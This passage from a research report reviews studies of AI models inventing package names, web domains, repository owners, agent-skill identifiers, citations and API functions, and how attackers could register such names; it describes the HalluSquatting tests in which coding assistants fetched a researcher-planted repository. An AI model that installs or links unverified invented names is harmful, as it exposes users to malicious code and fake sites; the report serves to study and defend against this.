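| GPT-5.4-mini in OpenCode | 92.2% | 287 | 23.3% |

In Claude Code, Sonnet usually recommended nothing, and the number of invented names fell by 97 percent. GPT-5.4-mini invented more than three times as many names in OpenClaw as it did alone. So a probe of the bare model would have greatly overestimated the risk in one product and underestimated it in another. OpenClaw and OpenCode used a different search tool from the bare GPT model, so we can't say how much of the change came from the search tool.

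There is less evidence for packages. In *Slopsquatting: Hallucination in Coding Agents and Vibe Coding*, Park (2025) of the security company Trend Micro gave 100 web-development tasks to 11 models. Park then manually ran the ten tasks with the most invented package names in three coding agents. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI invented roughly half as many packages as the models alone. The code editor Cursor, which Park had connected to live documentation and web search, invented fewer still, though not zero. The agents erred on the same kinds of complex tasks as the models alone, but Park doesn't say how often the names were identical.

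The halving probably overstates what the agents' tools achieve. Park picked the tasks on which the bare models had done worst, and some of those bad results will have been due to chance. Running the bare models again on the same ten tasks would probably have produced fewer invented names too. The models were from 2024 and early 2025, and current agents may check names more often.

None of these studies isolates the effect of project files. The 34 package names in Schipper's transcripts do come from real work, and none appears to be invented. But with so few names, the true share of invented names could still be as high as about 8 percent, even if each name is an independent test. Hsu, Yu and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Harmless Yet Harmful*, that added instructions can raise the rate of invented packages, including inside coding agents.

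### When the model changes

A new version of a model can make a list of its errors out of date. Spira and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 for the owners of ten recent repositories, 100 times for each. GPT-5.1 was wrong practically every time. GPT-5.2 was wrong only 2 percent of the time on one repository and 55 percent on another, but was still always wrong on the other eight. Even for those eight, the two versions may have given different wrong names. Spira and colleagues think that models get the owner right when the repository is in their training text, so an update with newer text should remove some errors about recent projects, though the updated model may still get even newer projects wrong.

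Outsiders may not know when a model has been updated. DeepSeek's interface uses a general name for its current model instead of a fixed version, which may be why some of Churilov's answers carried a newer model's identifier. The DeepSeek list may therefore mix the errors of two models, or describe one that users can no longer access.

The best test for packages would compare the names from 2024 with those from 2026. Churilov reused the 2024 questions but doesn't report how many of the old names came back. Spracklen and colleagues share their full list only with verified researchers, to keep it from attackers. This also makes it harder for others to find out how quickly such a list goes out of date.

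## Invented web addresses, repositories and agent skills

An attacker cannot use an invented name they are unable to claim, even if many models repeat it. The fourth premise therefore depends on the rules of the naming system. Models invent names in many systems besides package registries, including internet domains, code repositories and marketplaces for agent skills.

### Who can claim a name

The main difference between these systems is whether a name includes an owner. PyPI's names stand alone, so anyone can register an unused one. npm has standalone names too, but also scoped names of the form "@owner/package", which only the owner can publish, so no outsider can register "@ember/service". If a scope has no owner, however, anyone can create it and publish under it. GitHub works similarly, since a repository's address combines an account name with a project name.

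| Naming system | Who can claim an unused name | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Flat package names (PyPI, unscoped npm) | Anyone with an account | Free |
| npm scopes | Only the scope's owner, but anyone can create an unused scope | Free for public packages |
| Internet domains | Anyone, through a registrar | A yearly fee, low for common endings |
| Repositories under an account (GitHub) | Only the account holder, but anyone can open an account with an unused name | Free |
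| Skills on ClawHub, the marketplace for the assistant OpenClaw | Anyone with an account, if the skill's short identifier is unused | Free, with automated security checks |

Registering a single domain or GitHub account can cover many invented names, because its holder controls every page and subdomain on the domain or every repository under the account. In *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025), a small Llama model recommended 26 different plugins for GitHub's build service that all belonged to the same nonexistent account.

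But most invented addresses already have an owner. The same paper tested four models from 2023 and 2024 on coding questions. Between 70 and 96 percent of the build plugins they recommended did not exist, but only 15 to 35 percent of the accounts behind those plugins were free to claim. Among the web domains in the models' code, 1.7 to 3.4 percent were available for registration. Some of these had once been real, including one that had belonged to a JavaScript package people still download. Its owner had let it expire, so the model was repeating outdated information.

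### Domains that models invent for well-known brands

Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting*, published on June 30, 2026, reports the largest count of invented domains. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells filters against dangerous web addresses, and the article recommends several of the company's products.

The study covers 913 brands in fields such as technology, finance, healthcare and government. For each brand, a program looked up the products, customer portals and developer pages, then wrote realistic requests for web addresses, using wording that tends to make models accept a false premise or fill in missing details. Removing near-duplicates left 685,339 prompts. Two small, cheap models from 2025, which Unit 42 does not name, answered them at temperatures of 0.1, 0.7 and 1.5 and produced 2.1 million different addresses. Because the prompts were meant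 to bring out errors, the error rates are weak evidence of how often the models err in ordinary use.

| Result of the check | Addresses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as malicious | 13,229 | 0.61% |
| High risk, such as parked domains or pages with too little content to judge | 41,313 | 1.90% |
| Did not resolve | 809,455 | 37.28% |

The 13,229 malicious addresses already existed when Unit 42 checked them. Some may be invented names that an attacker had claimed earlier, and others may be known malicious sites or hacked real sites. The article does not separate these cases, so we cannot tell from the figure how often attackers claim invented domains.

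Only the last group can contain domains that are open to registration, and the article gives two inconsistent figures for them. Its headline figure is about 250,000 unregistered domains. It also says that 10.8 percent of the group, about 87,630 addresses, had an unregistered domain, and that the rest were missing pages or subdomains of existing domains. Those addresses can contain at most 87,630 different domains, so unless the categories mean something other than their descriptions, an attacker could buy about a third of the headline number or less. The missing-page category, nearly half of the group, is also puzzling, because a domain lookup uses only the domain part of an address and cannot detect a missing page.

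The first model had a higher share of dead addresses, but the second had more with claimable domains. Of the first model's addresses, 44.6 percent did not resolve, compared with 27.5 percent of the second's. But 20 percent of the second model's dead addresses had an unregistered domain, which is roughly 50,000 addresses by the published totals, against fewer than 40,000 for the first model. Lowering the temperature didn't help much. The share of dead addresses was 34.6 percent at 0.1, 32.5 percent at 0.7 and 43.1 percent at 1.5.

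Models with web search give fewer dead addresses, but still a fair number. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the links cited by ten models and research agents. They counted a link as invented if it did not load and the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, had no copy of it. A real page that had gone offline without being archived would also count as invented. The rates ranged from 3.0 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3 percent for Google's research agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rao and colleagues did not check how many of the links had unregistered domains, but Unit 42's breakdown suggests a small minority did.

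### Ranking the domains and waiting for someone to register them

Unit 42 put the unregistered domains on a watch list and prioritized them using two measures. "Thermal hallucination persistence" is how consistently a model gives the same domain across temperatures. A domain that still appears at 0.1 ranks high. (Earlier in this report, "persistence" refers to repeated runs at one temperature.) "Cross-model hallucination consensus" is whether different models give the same domain for the same prompt. Unit 42 publishes no formula for either measure and doesn't say how many domains scored high.

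The best-documented example involves the online marketplace of a national postal service. On March 8, 2026, the probe collected 13 invented addresses on one domain that resembled the marketplace's own. They came from both models and from all three temperatures. Twenty-three days later, on March 31, somebody registered the domain and put up a copy of the marketplace to steal payment details.

| Target of the imitation | Time from prediction to registration |
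|---|---|
| Postal service's delivery app | 51 days |
| Online betting company | 45 days |
| Second betting company | 40 days |
| Regional European bank | 35 days (the domain had been registered before) |
| Postal service's marketplace | 23 days |
| Bank in the United Arab Emirates | Registered 11 months before the prediction |

The article's summary gives a range of 18 to 51 days, but it does not describe the 18-day case.

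### Did the attackers get the names from a model?

According to Unit 42, the attacker in the marketplace case and its own probe "arrived at the spoofed domain via the same mechanism", meaning a model's predictable error. Its evidence is an AI coding assistant's project folder, which the attacker left on the server. The session logs, as Unit 42 describes them, show that the assistant helped to copy the real shop and write the server's code. The article mentions no request for a domain name, so the attacker may have thought of the address unaided.

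The UAE bank case is evidence against the claim. An attacker registered that domain on April 1, 2025, the same month the first of the two models came out and two months before the second. The attacker might have used an older model, but it seems more likely that they added an ordinary word to the bank's name, as the models later did. Unit 42 reads the case as proof that such names are "structurally inevitable", but if they are, people will think of them too. In the betting cases, one person registered both domains within 18 minutes, which looks as if they were working through a list of brands.

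Some matches would also occur by chance, because people register so many domains. TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe* reports that the security company Infoblox counted about 65,000 re-registrations of expired domains a day in the first half of 2026, close to a fifth of all new registrations. That implies more than 300,000 registrations a day, or over 15 million in 51 days. A watch list with tens of thousands of plausible brand names would probably get a few hits in that time even if no attacker had ever asked a model.

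A better test would check whether attackers take more names from the watch list than from an equally long list of brand names that people, or a simple rule, had put together without a model. Churilov made a related comparison for packages and found that outsiders claimed invented names no more often when the list was public. Unit 42 does not even report what share of its watch list anyone registered, or whether attackers favoured the domains that scored high on its two measures.

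Where the name came from matters less to a user who follows a model's link to a fake bank. But the article does not show that any victim arrived through a model, and fake sites can also get visitors from e-mails, text messages and advertisements. CircleID's *Phantom Squatting*, a commentary for the domain industry, repeats as fact that attackers are exploiting invented domains. The watch list could be useful to defenders even if no attacker uses models, as long as it predicts registrations better than a list made by a simple rule.

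### Projects too new for the model to know

Researchers studying repositories have gone further by claiming an invented name themselves and counting how often assistants fetched what they had put there. Spira and colleagues call this attack HalluSquatting. An attacker would look for projects that are popular, so many people ask for them, and recent, so they are often missing from the model's training text. People usually remember a project's name but not its owner, the GitHub account that hosts it.

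Their test of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on ten recent repositories, mentioned above, was part of a larger test of six models. The recent repositories were all from 2025 and on GitHub's trending list. The larger test also included five famous projects from 2013 to 2018 for comparison. The models had no tools.

| Model | Wrong owner, 2025 projects | Wrong owner, old projects |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 1.8% |
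| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 99.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.3% | 0% |

On average, the models got the owner wrong in 92.4 percent of answers about the recent projects and 0.9 percent of those about the old ones. They gave correct owners only for projects created before their training data ended. The old projects also had more stars, which are GitHub users' bookmarks. Each had more than 180,000, and none of the recent ones had more than about 51,000, so the models might also do badly on little-known projects from 2015.

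Far fewer of these errors would help an attacker. In 27 percent of the 6,000 answers about recent projects, the owner did not exist on GitHub, so anyone could have opened an account with that name. The share ranged from 2.8 to 58 percent across projects. In most of the other wrong answers, the owner was a real but unrelated account, where an outsider cannot create a repository. For an attacker who registers one of the missing names, q in the estimate of installations above, n × q × a, is only the share of answers that give that name.

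In 26 of the 60 combinations of model and project, a single answer made up more than half of the responses, and in 12 it made up at least 90 percent. In other combinations, the errors were spread over as many as 91 different addresses. To find names that work across models, Spira and colleagues average each address's share of the answers across all the models, so that each model counts equally. An address that makes up 90 percent of one model's answers, 60 percent of another's and none of the other four's scores 25 percent.

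For five of the ten projects, the highest-scoring address was open to registration, with scores from 23 to 35 percent. For three others, it was the project's real address, so it was no use to an attacker. Of 1,616 different addresses, only 18 were both registrable and given by at least two models. Two of these came from all six models and made up about a third of the answers for their projects.

Models from all three companies often built the owner's name from the project's name, so an attacker could guess such an address without asking a model. The domains had the same problem, since someone may have registered a domain that a model predicted only because the name was obvious.

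### What a prior search changes

In Cursor CLI, as described above, the address was nearly always right when the agent searched the web first and nearly always wrong when it didn't. How often the agent searched varied by model. When told to copy one of the recent projects, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models searched in 59 to 99 percent of runs and gave a wrong owner in 1.5 to 8 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 searched in 73 percent of runs and made no errors in its 155 usable answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in 31 percent of runs and was wrong 71.5 percent of the time.

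The error rate also depends on the product. Google's Gemini CLI, running Gemini 2.5 Flash, searched in about 15 percent of 500 runs. It gave a usable address in 287 of the 500, and 82 percent of those addresses were wrong. An update can change the result within months. With the same model and project, the January 2026 version of Cursor CLI gave a claimable wrong address in 65 to 75 percent of runs. The April version's error rate was 5.6 percent when it was told directly to copy the project, but still 90 percent when it was asked to print the command.

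A search doesn't always find the right answer. For one project that shares its name with others, all three models tested were wrong about half the time, even when the user asked directly about the address.

### Skills with two names

ClawHub lists more than 56,000 skills. Each has a title for people to read and a short identifier for installing it, and the two often differ. When a user asks for a skill by its title, the assistant has to work out the identifier, much as a programmer who knows only an import name has to work out which package to install.

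Spira and colleagues picked 14 skills whose names looked likely to cause trouble and asked OpenClaw, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to install each one ten times. In 127 of the 140 runs (91 percent), the assistant chose an identifier that nobody had registered, and in the other 13 it found the right one. For most of the skills, the error occurred every time, hence the paper's figure of "up to 100%". Because the researchers selected the skills for their names, the 91 percent is not a rate for the whole marketplace.

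For one of the most popular skills, four models from Anthropic and OpenAI chose the same unregistered identifier in 38 of 40 runs. Sonnet 4.6 made this kind of error in 85 of 90 runs across three skills and three assistants.

In one group of these errors, the assistants dropped a word from the skill's name, probably because they took it for filler. The word appears constantly in ClawHub's installation guide, which the assistant reads with every request to install something. Six chat models that answered without the guide never made this error, though some invented other ways to install the skill. The error did not come from the model's training, so a probe of the models alone would have missed a name that the assistants gave almost every time.

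Search helped less than it did with repositories. Three of the 14 skills are documented in Chinese, and the marketplace's search did not list the real skill among its first ten results for requests in English. After the researchers registered the mistaken identifiers, these ranked first, with scores two to three times those of the next result. A search could then no longer expose the error and instead seemed to confirm it.

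In the study by Yuan and colleagues, users described a task without asking for a skill by name, and the invented names also repeated. The same name appeared in up to 7.8 of 10 runs, and the 500 most common names made up 57 percent of all invented recommendations in their test of persistence. Like Lanyado with the npm package, the researchers then acted as both attacker and victim. They published a harmless placeholder on GitHub under one of the names. Claude Code recommended the name and, when told to install the skill, found the placeholder and installed it.

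### The planted repository and the companies' replies

For the main test on GitHub, Spira and colleagues used a sixteenth project, which had about 25,000 stars. They registered the owner name that models most often invented for it, put a copy of the real project under that account, and asked six coding assistants to copy the project by name, 20 times each.

| Assistant | Model | Fetched the planted copy |
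|---|---|---|
| Windsurf | SWE-1.5 | 20 of 20 |
| Cursor CLI | Grok Code | 17 of 20 |
| Cline | KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | 11 of 20 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 | 10 of 20 |
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 of 20 |
| Copilot Chat | GPT-4.1 | 7 of 20 |

This project was an unusually easy target. Its top invented address scored 51 to 57 percent, while no address for the other ten recent projects scored above 35 percent. An attacker who took the next project on the trending list would probably do worse.

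The paper's abstract gives a peak of 85 percent for repositories, but it is unclear what this figure measures. The Hacker News' *New HalluSquatting Attack Could Trick AI Coding Assistants Into Installing Botnet Malware* (2026) describes it as the highest rate at which assistants gave the same wrong name. But GPT-5.1 in Cursor CLI gave the planted address in 91 percent of runs, and Windsurf fetched it every time, both above 85 percent. In any case, the figure is a maximum for chosen targets, not a typical rate.

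The researchers tried to avoid harming anyone outside the team. Anyone who fetched the repository or one of the test skills by mistake got a working copy of the original, and the researchers hid the repository whenever they were not testing. They deleted everything at the end, which may have left the names free for someone else to take. The OECD's *HalluSquatting Attack Exploits AI Coding Assistants to Spread Botnet Malware*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, nevertheless classifies the work as an incident in which harm occurred. An AI system wrote the entry's explanation, which treats the demonstration as a real attack.

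Most of the companies regarded the problem as someone else's responsibility. GitHub replied that creating repositories under available names is "expected behavior" and that the risk comes from the assistants. Cursor, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI said the problem fell outside their bug bounty programmes, though xAI's safety team later accepted the report for evaluation. OpenClaw closed the report because its security policy treats anything a user chooses to install as trusted. Google filed a bug with the responsible team, and Cline said it would consider warnings.

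ClawHub was the most receptive. It agreed that invented identifiers are a supply-chain risk, though it pointed out that a malicious skill would still have to get past its automated checks. It said it was considering reserving risky identifiers and checking new ones for similarity to existing names. It may also get assistants to look up a skill before installing it.

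## Invented citations

Models also invent the titles of papers, books and court cases, and a probe can collect these much as it collects package names. Titles aren't registered, so an attacker can't claim an invented one the way they can claim a package name. Checking whether a title is real is harder than checking a package name, because a paper missing from a bibliographic database may just be old, obscure or in another language. A reference also has several parts, and a model can get some of them right and others wrong.

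### Real, garbled and invented references

Most references give a title, authors, a venue (such as a journal or conference) and a year. Comparing each part with the databases separates three kinds. (ICLR and SIGCSE are computer-science conferences.)

| Kind | Result of the lookup | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real | All parts point to the same work | Hendrycks and colleagues, "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty", ICLR 2020 |
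| Garbled | Some parts point to a real work, but others do not fit it | "K-12 Teacher Experiences from Online Professional Development for Teaching APCSA", SIGCSE 2023, with four authors who did not write it and a page number at which no paper starts |
| Invented | No such work exists | Williamson, "Education governance and datafication", *European Educational Research Journal*, 2021 |

The garbled example comes from *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of papers on computing education. The four names belong to prominent researchers in the field, and a program that checked only the title would accept the reference. The invented example names a real journal and a real scholar, Ben Williamson, who studies education at the University of Edinburgh. He has published in that journal and works on all three subjects in the title, but he never wrote the article.

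A reference to a real paper can look invented if its title is wrong. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, found a reference with the right authors and venue but a title so much shorter than the real one that Google Scholar and DBLP, a computer science bibliography, returned nothing. They located the paper only by searching by hand.

Automatic checks produce many false alarms. Xu and colleagues ran 2.2 million references from 56,381 conference papers through a program that flagged a reference if no title in the program's sources was at least 90 percent similar to the cited one. It flagged 2,530, and sixteen assistants spent about a month checking them. About half (1,301) were real, 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources, 136 were garbled, and 603 were references that nobody could trace. In the computing-education audit, the manual check confirmed only 30 of 464 candidates.

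Checks that rely on titles also miss wrong author names. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) had models write references from memory on 50 computer-science topics, and author names were the least accurate part for every model. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, scores each reference out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. He counts a reference as real if it scores 80 or more. The garbled SIGCSE reference has the right title and year, so it would get 80 and pass.

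Asking a model to check the references doesn't help much. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 100 references, half of them valid, with web search switched on. The models judged 38 percent correctly on average, which is worse than guessing.

### Rates by model and field

Naser reports that Walters and Wilder checked 636 references by hand in 2023 and found that GPT-3.5 had made up 55 percent of its references and GPT-4 18 percent. The newer tests are much larger, but their rates depend heavily on what counts as an error. Naser tested ten small and mid-sized models without web search in four fields. The strict rate in the table counts references scoring below 80 as false, and the lenient rate counts only those below 65.

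| Model | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

Naser uses the strict rate, but the lenient one is probably closer to the share of references to works that don't exist. Fifty-eight percent of the references that Naser counts as hallucinated scored from 65 to 79, and a separate check of 75 references in that range found that 71 were genuine. Only 6 percent of the references counted as hallucinated resembled no known publication.

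Both columns also understate how badly the models did from memory, because some of Naser's prompts supplied a list of papers to choose from. When the models had to recall papers, 74.1 percent of the references failed the strict test if the prompt asked for recent work, and 55.0 percent failed if it asked for classics. The failure rate across the whole data set was lower, at 42 percent, presumably because of the supplied lists.

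Xu and colleagues asked 13 models, most of them larger than those Naser tested, for references in 40 areas of computer science. The prompt demanded an exact number of references and forbade an empty list, so a model that knew too few papers had to make some up to follow its instructions. The share of false references ranged from 14.2 percent for DeepSeek V3.1 to 94.9 percent for Tencent's Hunyuan. It was 21.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, 50.9 percent for GPT-5 and 59.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Llama 4 Maverick's share was 45.8 percent, more than three times DeepSeek's, although Llama did slightly better than DeepSeek on Naser's lenient measure. Almost all the models in both tests date from 2024 and 2025, and Naser deliberately left out the largest ones, so neither test shows how the best current models do.

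The rates also differ widely between fields. Naser's strict rate was 26.6 percent for language processing and AI, 39.4 percent for biomedicine, 41.8 percent for climate and environmental science and 50.1 percent for structural engineering. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, the average over all models ranged from 28.8 percent for language processing to 80.2 percent for digital libraries. Of the references dated 2000, 27.6 percent were false, compared with 98.8 percent of those dated 2025. This fits the pattern for packages, where models also did worse on recent topics. Many 2025 papers appeared after the models' training data ended.

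It is unclear how much web search reduces these rates. Xu and colleagues ran every model with and without search, and the average rate was 52.7 percent without it and 54.8 percent with it. GPT-5's rate rose from 42.5 to 59.0 percent. But they turned on search through an outside service, together with step-by-step reasoning, and warn that this may not have activated the companies' own search tools.

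Rao and colleagues tested models that did search, but they checked web links, not bibliographic details. Across 32 fields and three models from 2025, the share of dead links ranged from 5.4 percent in business to 11.4 percent in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on health care, the share was 17.4 percent. Some of the dead links will have led to real pages that have since moved.

Legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinate 17 to 33 percent of the time, according to a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). That figure covers all kinds of false answers, so the share of invented cases must be lower.

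### How many reach papers and courts

Authors remove some false references before they publish, so the rates in published work are far lower. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked the titles of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some titles could not be matched even before ChatGPT, so the researchers used that earlier share as a baseline and attributed the excess to language models. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39 percent of references on the preprint server arXiv, 1.91 percent on SSRN, which hosts mainly social-science papers, and 0.27 percent in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They estimate that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025 across these three and the biology server bioRxiv.

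Another audit of PubMed Central, published in The Lancet by Maxim Topaz and colleagues, found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. The rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025. With an average of 39 references per paper, the later rate is about 0.013 percent of references, a twentieth of the estimate by Zhao, Wang and colleagues.

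Topaz and colleagues counted a reference as invented only if its title was missing from four databases. Their estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out invented titles that have been added to a database. Zhao, Wang and colleagues attributed the whole rise in unmatched references to AI. Their larger estimate is too high if authors also began to cite more works that databases don't cover. Both audits found a steep rise from mid-2024.

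The published errors also seem to differ in kind from those in raw model output. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 100 false references in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Of these, 66 were complete fabrications, whereas the failures Naser found were mostly garbled versions of real papers. One likely reason is that the audits look for titles that nobody can find, so they miss most garbled references.

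Invented citations also turn up in court filings. In August 2025 an Arizona federal judge sanctioned a lawyer whose brief had 19 citations, 12 of them faulty. According to Cronkite News (2025), three of the cases did not exist, although each came with a case number and the initials of a real judge. Checking a case by name is unreliable because many lawsuits have similar names. One of the three was "Brown v. Colvin". Brown is a common surname and Colvin is the name of a former acting head of the Social Security Administration, so there may well be real cases called that. A check has to match the court, case number and date as well.

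*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database, collects decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It had an estimated 712 entries in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 on October 10, 2026, according to the software vendor Vaquill (2026). Some entries concern false quotations from real cases. The database leaves out filings that nobody caught, and because it counts decisions, its totals don't show whether the same invented case has appeared in several filings.

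### Whether the same references come back

An adversary who wants to exploit an invented reference needs one that the model will give to many people. Xu and colleagues ran each prompt between 4 and 12 times and pooled the references from all the runs. They measured repetition as 1 minus the ratio of different titles to total references, so ten references with eight different titles score 20 percent. The score stays below 100 percent even when every run gives the same answer. Four identical runs score 75 percent, and twelve score 92 percent.

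| Model | False references | Repetition among real references | Repetition among false references |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.2% | 58% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.8% | 57% | 18% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.8% | 47% | 10% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 51% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.5% | 55% | 7% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.0% | 38% | 4% |

Most false references appear only once, but the four models with the lowest error rates have the most repetition among their errors. Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern on science and trivia questions, where larger models lost the errors that varied but kept the persistent ones. The repetition could also come from mistakes in the check. If the program marks a real but poorly indexed paper as false, the model will keep citing it as it does other real papers, and such mistakes make up a larger share of an accurate model's "errors".

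Naser's results also suggest that most invented references appear only once. When Naser ran each prompt three times per model, 28.6 percent of the references that appeared in only one run matched a real publication, compared with 88.9 percent of those that appeared in two or three. Agreement between models was an even better sign. Only 16.5 percent of titles given by one model were real, compared with 95.6 percent of those given by at least three. The prompts with supplied lists may have inflated these figures, because every run and every model could pick the same real papers from a list. Still, repetition is much better evidence that a paper exists than that a package does.

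Length may explain part of the difference. If a model picks each word of a name with 80 percent probability, it produces the same ten-word title about 11 percent of the time and the same two-word package name 64 percent of the time. If this is right, the invented titles most likely to recur are short ones made of a field's standard terms.

Identical false references appear in published papers, but many of them spread by copying. The most frequent one Xu and colleagues found, a wrong title for the AugMix paper, appeared in 16 conference papers. They traced it to the citation button on OpenReview, the website that hosts the conference's papers. Of the 94 researchers whose survey answers they used, 41.5 percent admitted pasting reference entries without checking them.

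### The paper that Ben Williamson did not write

"Education governance and datafication" is the best-documented case of an invented paper that keeps reappearing. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) describes finding it cited in December 2025 in a manuscript submitted to a journal he edits. A web search turned up the same title attributed to a different journal, dated 2022, with Nelli Piattoeva as co-author. Williamson and Piattoeva have written together, but they did not write that paper. The University of Edinburgh's *AI is Inventing Academic Articles* (2026) also calls it a "phantom article".

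Google Scholar listed 43 citations of the nonexistent paper by the time Tay (2025) looked into the case in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*. When Google Scholar can't match a reference to a document, it may create an entry from the reference alone, and that entry collects citations like any other. Someone who searches for the title then finds what looks like a well-cited paper that isn't online.

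Tay also found citing papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The sources are of poor quality, so the dates may be wrong, but if they are right, a person may have made the original mistake. The later citations could come from people copying it, models inventing it again, or models finding it on the web. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises a study of the case, which concludes that such references are predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. That is plausible, but published citations alone can't distinguish repeated invention from copying. A better test would be to ask several models without web access for papers on the subject many times and count how often the title appears.

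Web search can make the problem worse. The free version of ChatGPT told Tay that the paper existed and gave a journal page as its source, but that page only cited the paper. A paid version identified the paper as fake only some of the time.

The large audit by Zhao, Wang and colleagues has a similar weakness. To avoid false alarms, they accept a reference as valid if Google Scholar shows several papers citing the same title. This is sensible for obscure real works, but it also accepts invented references that several papers share. The audit can therefore estimate how many invented references there are, but it will tend to miss the ones that recur.

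### What someone could gain from a predictable citation

The simplest gain is false authority. Someone can make a weak claim look well supported by having a model supply references, which often carry respected names. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found that real researchers whose names matched those on invented references had on average 68.8 percent more publications than researchers named on comparable real references. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* reports that two academics, John Skrentny and Brendan Cantwell, denied writing papers that an editorial in a higher-education journal had cited under their names. But false authority doesn't depend on predictability, since a reference that a model gives only once works just as well.

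An adversary could write a paper with a title that models keep inventing and post it on a website or preprint server. A reader who looked up the reference would then find a document, and a model that searched the web might use it as a source. The cited authors would still not match unless the adversary impersonated them, but a check of the title alone would succeed. The adversary could not normally claim an invented DOI, the permanent identifier of a paper, because publishers and repositories control their own blocks of numbers. An outsider also could not add an invented case to a court's records.

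Planting a paper under an invented title is probably a poor attack, by the same estimate used for packages, n × q × a. If 10,000 people a month ask a model for papers on some subject, 1 percent of the answers contain the invented title, and one reader in 20 looks it up, the planted paper would get five readers a month. An adversary could reach people through ordinary web searches by writing a paper on the subject with a good title, without predicting what a model will invent. Planting makes more sense for a title like the one credited to Williamson, which already has dozens of citations.

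Little of this has been observed. Tay and the large audits describe accidental spread, which weak checks make easy. Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate that 78.8 percent of nonexistent references get past arXiv's moderators. Of those they traced from bioRxiv preprints, 85.3 percent remained in the journal version. In *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, Topaz told CBS News that an AI app had put an invented reference into one of his papers, and that several rounds of review missed it before an editor noticed.

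The closest thing to deliberate use is in the Lancet audit, which found 15 fabricated references in eleven papers by two authors in the same surgical journal. Topaz and colleagues see this as a sign of a paper mill, a business that produces papers for sale. A paper mill needs references that look right, but it gains nothing from knowing which ones a model will repeat.

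## Invented functions and parameters in programming interfaces

A model can recommend the right package and still be wrong about what the package contains. Programs use a library through its API (application programming interface), the set of functions it offers, most of which take inputs called parameters. Online services also have APIs, which programs call over the network. A model can invent a function or a parameter much as it invents a package, but the consequences differ because only a library's owner can add functions to it.

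### What the errors look like

| Kind of error | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Invented function | `pandas.read_jsonl("data.jsonl")` | Python stops with an error at this line |
| Invented parameter | `json.loads(text, ignore_comments=True)` | Python stops with an error at this line |
| Invented parameter that the function ignores | `fetch(url, {timeout: 5000})` | JavaScript sends the request without a time limit |
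| Function that once existed | `scipy.histogram(values)` | Works in old versions of SciPy and fails in new ones |
| Real function used wrongly | `"text.txt".strip(".txt")` | Python returns "e" instead of "text" |

The first two examples come from *HalluHard*, a set of difficult test questions by Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026). They are the least dangerous because the error is obvious. In Python, however, the error appears only when the program reaches the faulty line, so an invented function in rarely used code can go unnoticed for months.

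The third and fifth give no error. JavaScript's "fetch" ignores unsupported options, so the request won't time out after five seconds as the programmer expects. "strip" removes any of the listed characters from both ends of a text, not a particular ending.

The last kind may not count as a hallucination. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, use the word only for code that directly contradicts the request, the surrounding code or known facts, and treat faulty reasoning as an ordinary error. By that standard "strip" could be either, depending on whether the model was wrong about the function or just made a careless mistake. A probe can't distinguish the two because it examines only the code.

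### Checking a call

The simplest check compares each call with the library's own definitions. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) did this for cloud services in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*. They made an empty copy of each function with the same required and optional parameters, and counted a call as valid if Python could match it to the copy.

In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) also recorded which functions and parameters existed in each of 29 versions of three Python libraries (PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy), so they can tell a function that never existed from one that belongs to another version. They count a function as present only if it appears in both the documentation and the installed package, because neither is a reliable list alone. For example, PyTorch's "torch.Size" was available from the earliest releases but missing from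 the documentation until July 2024.

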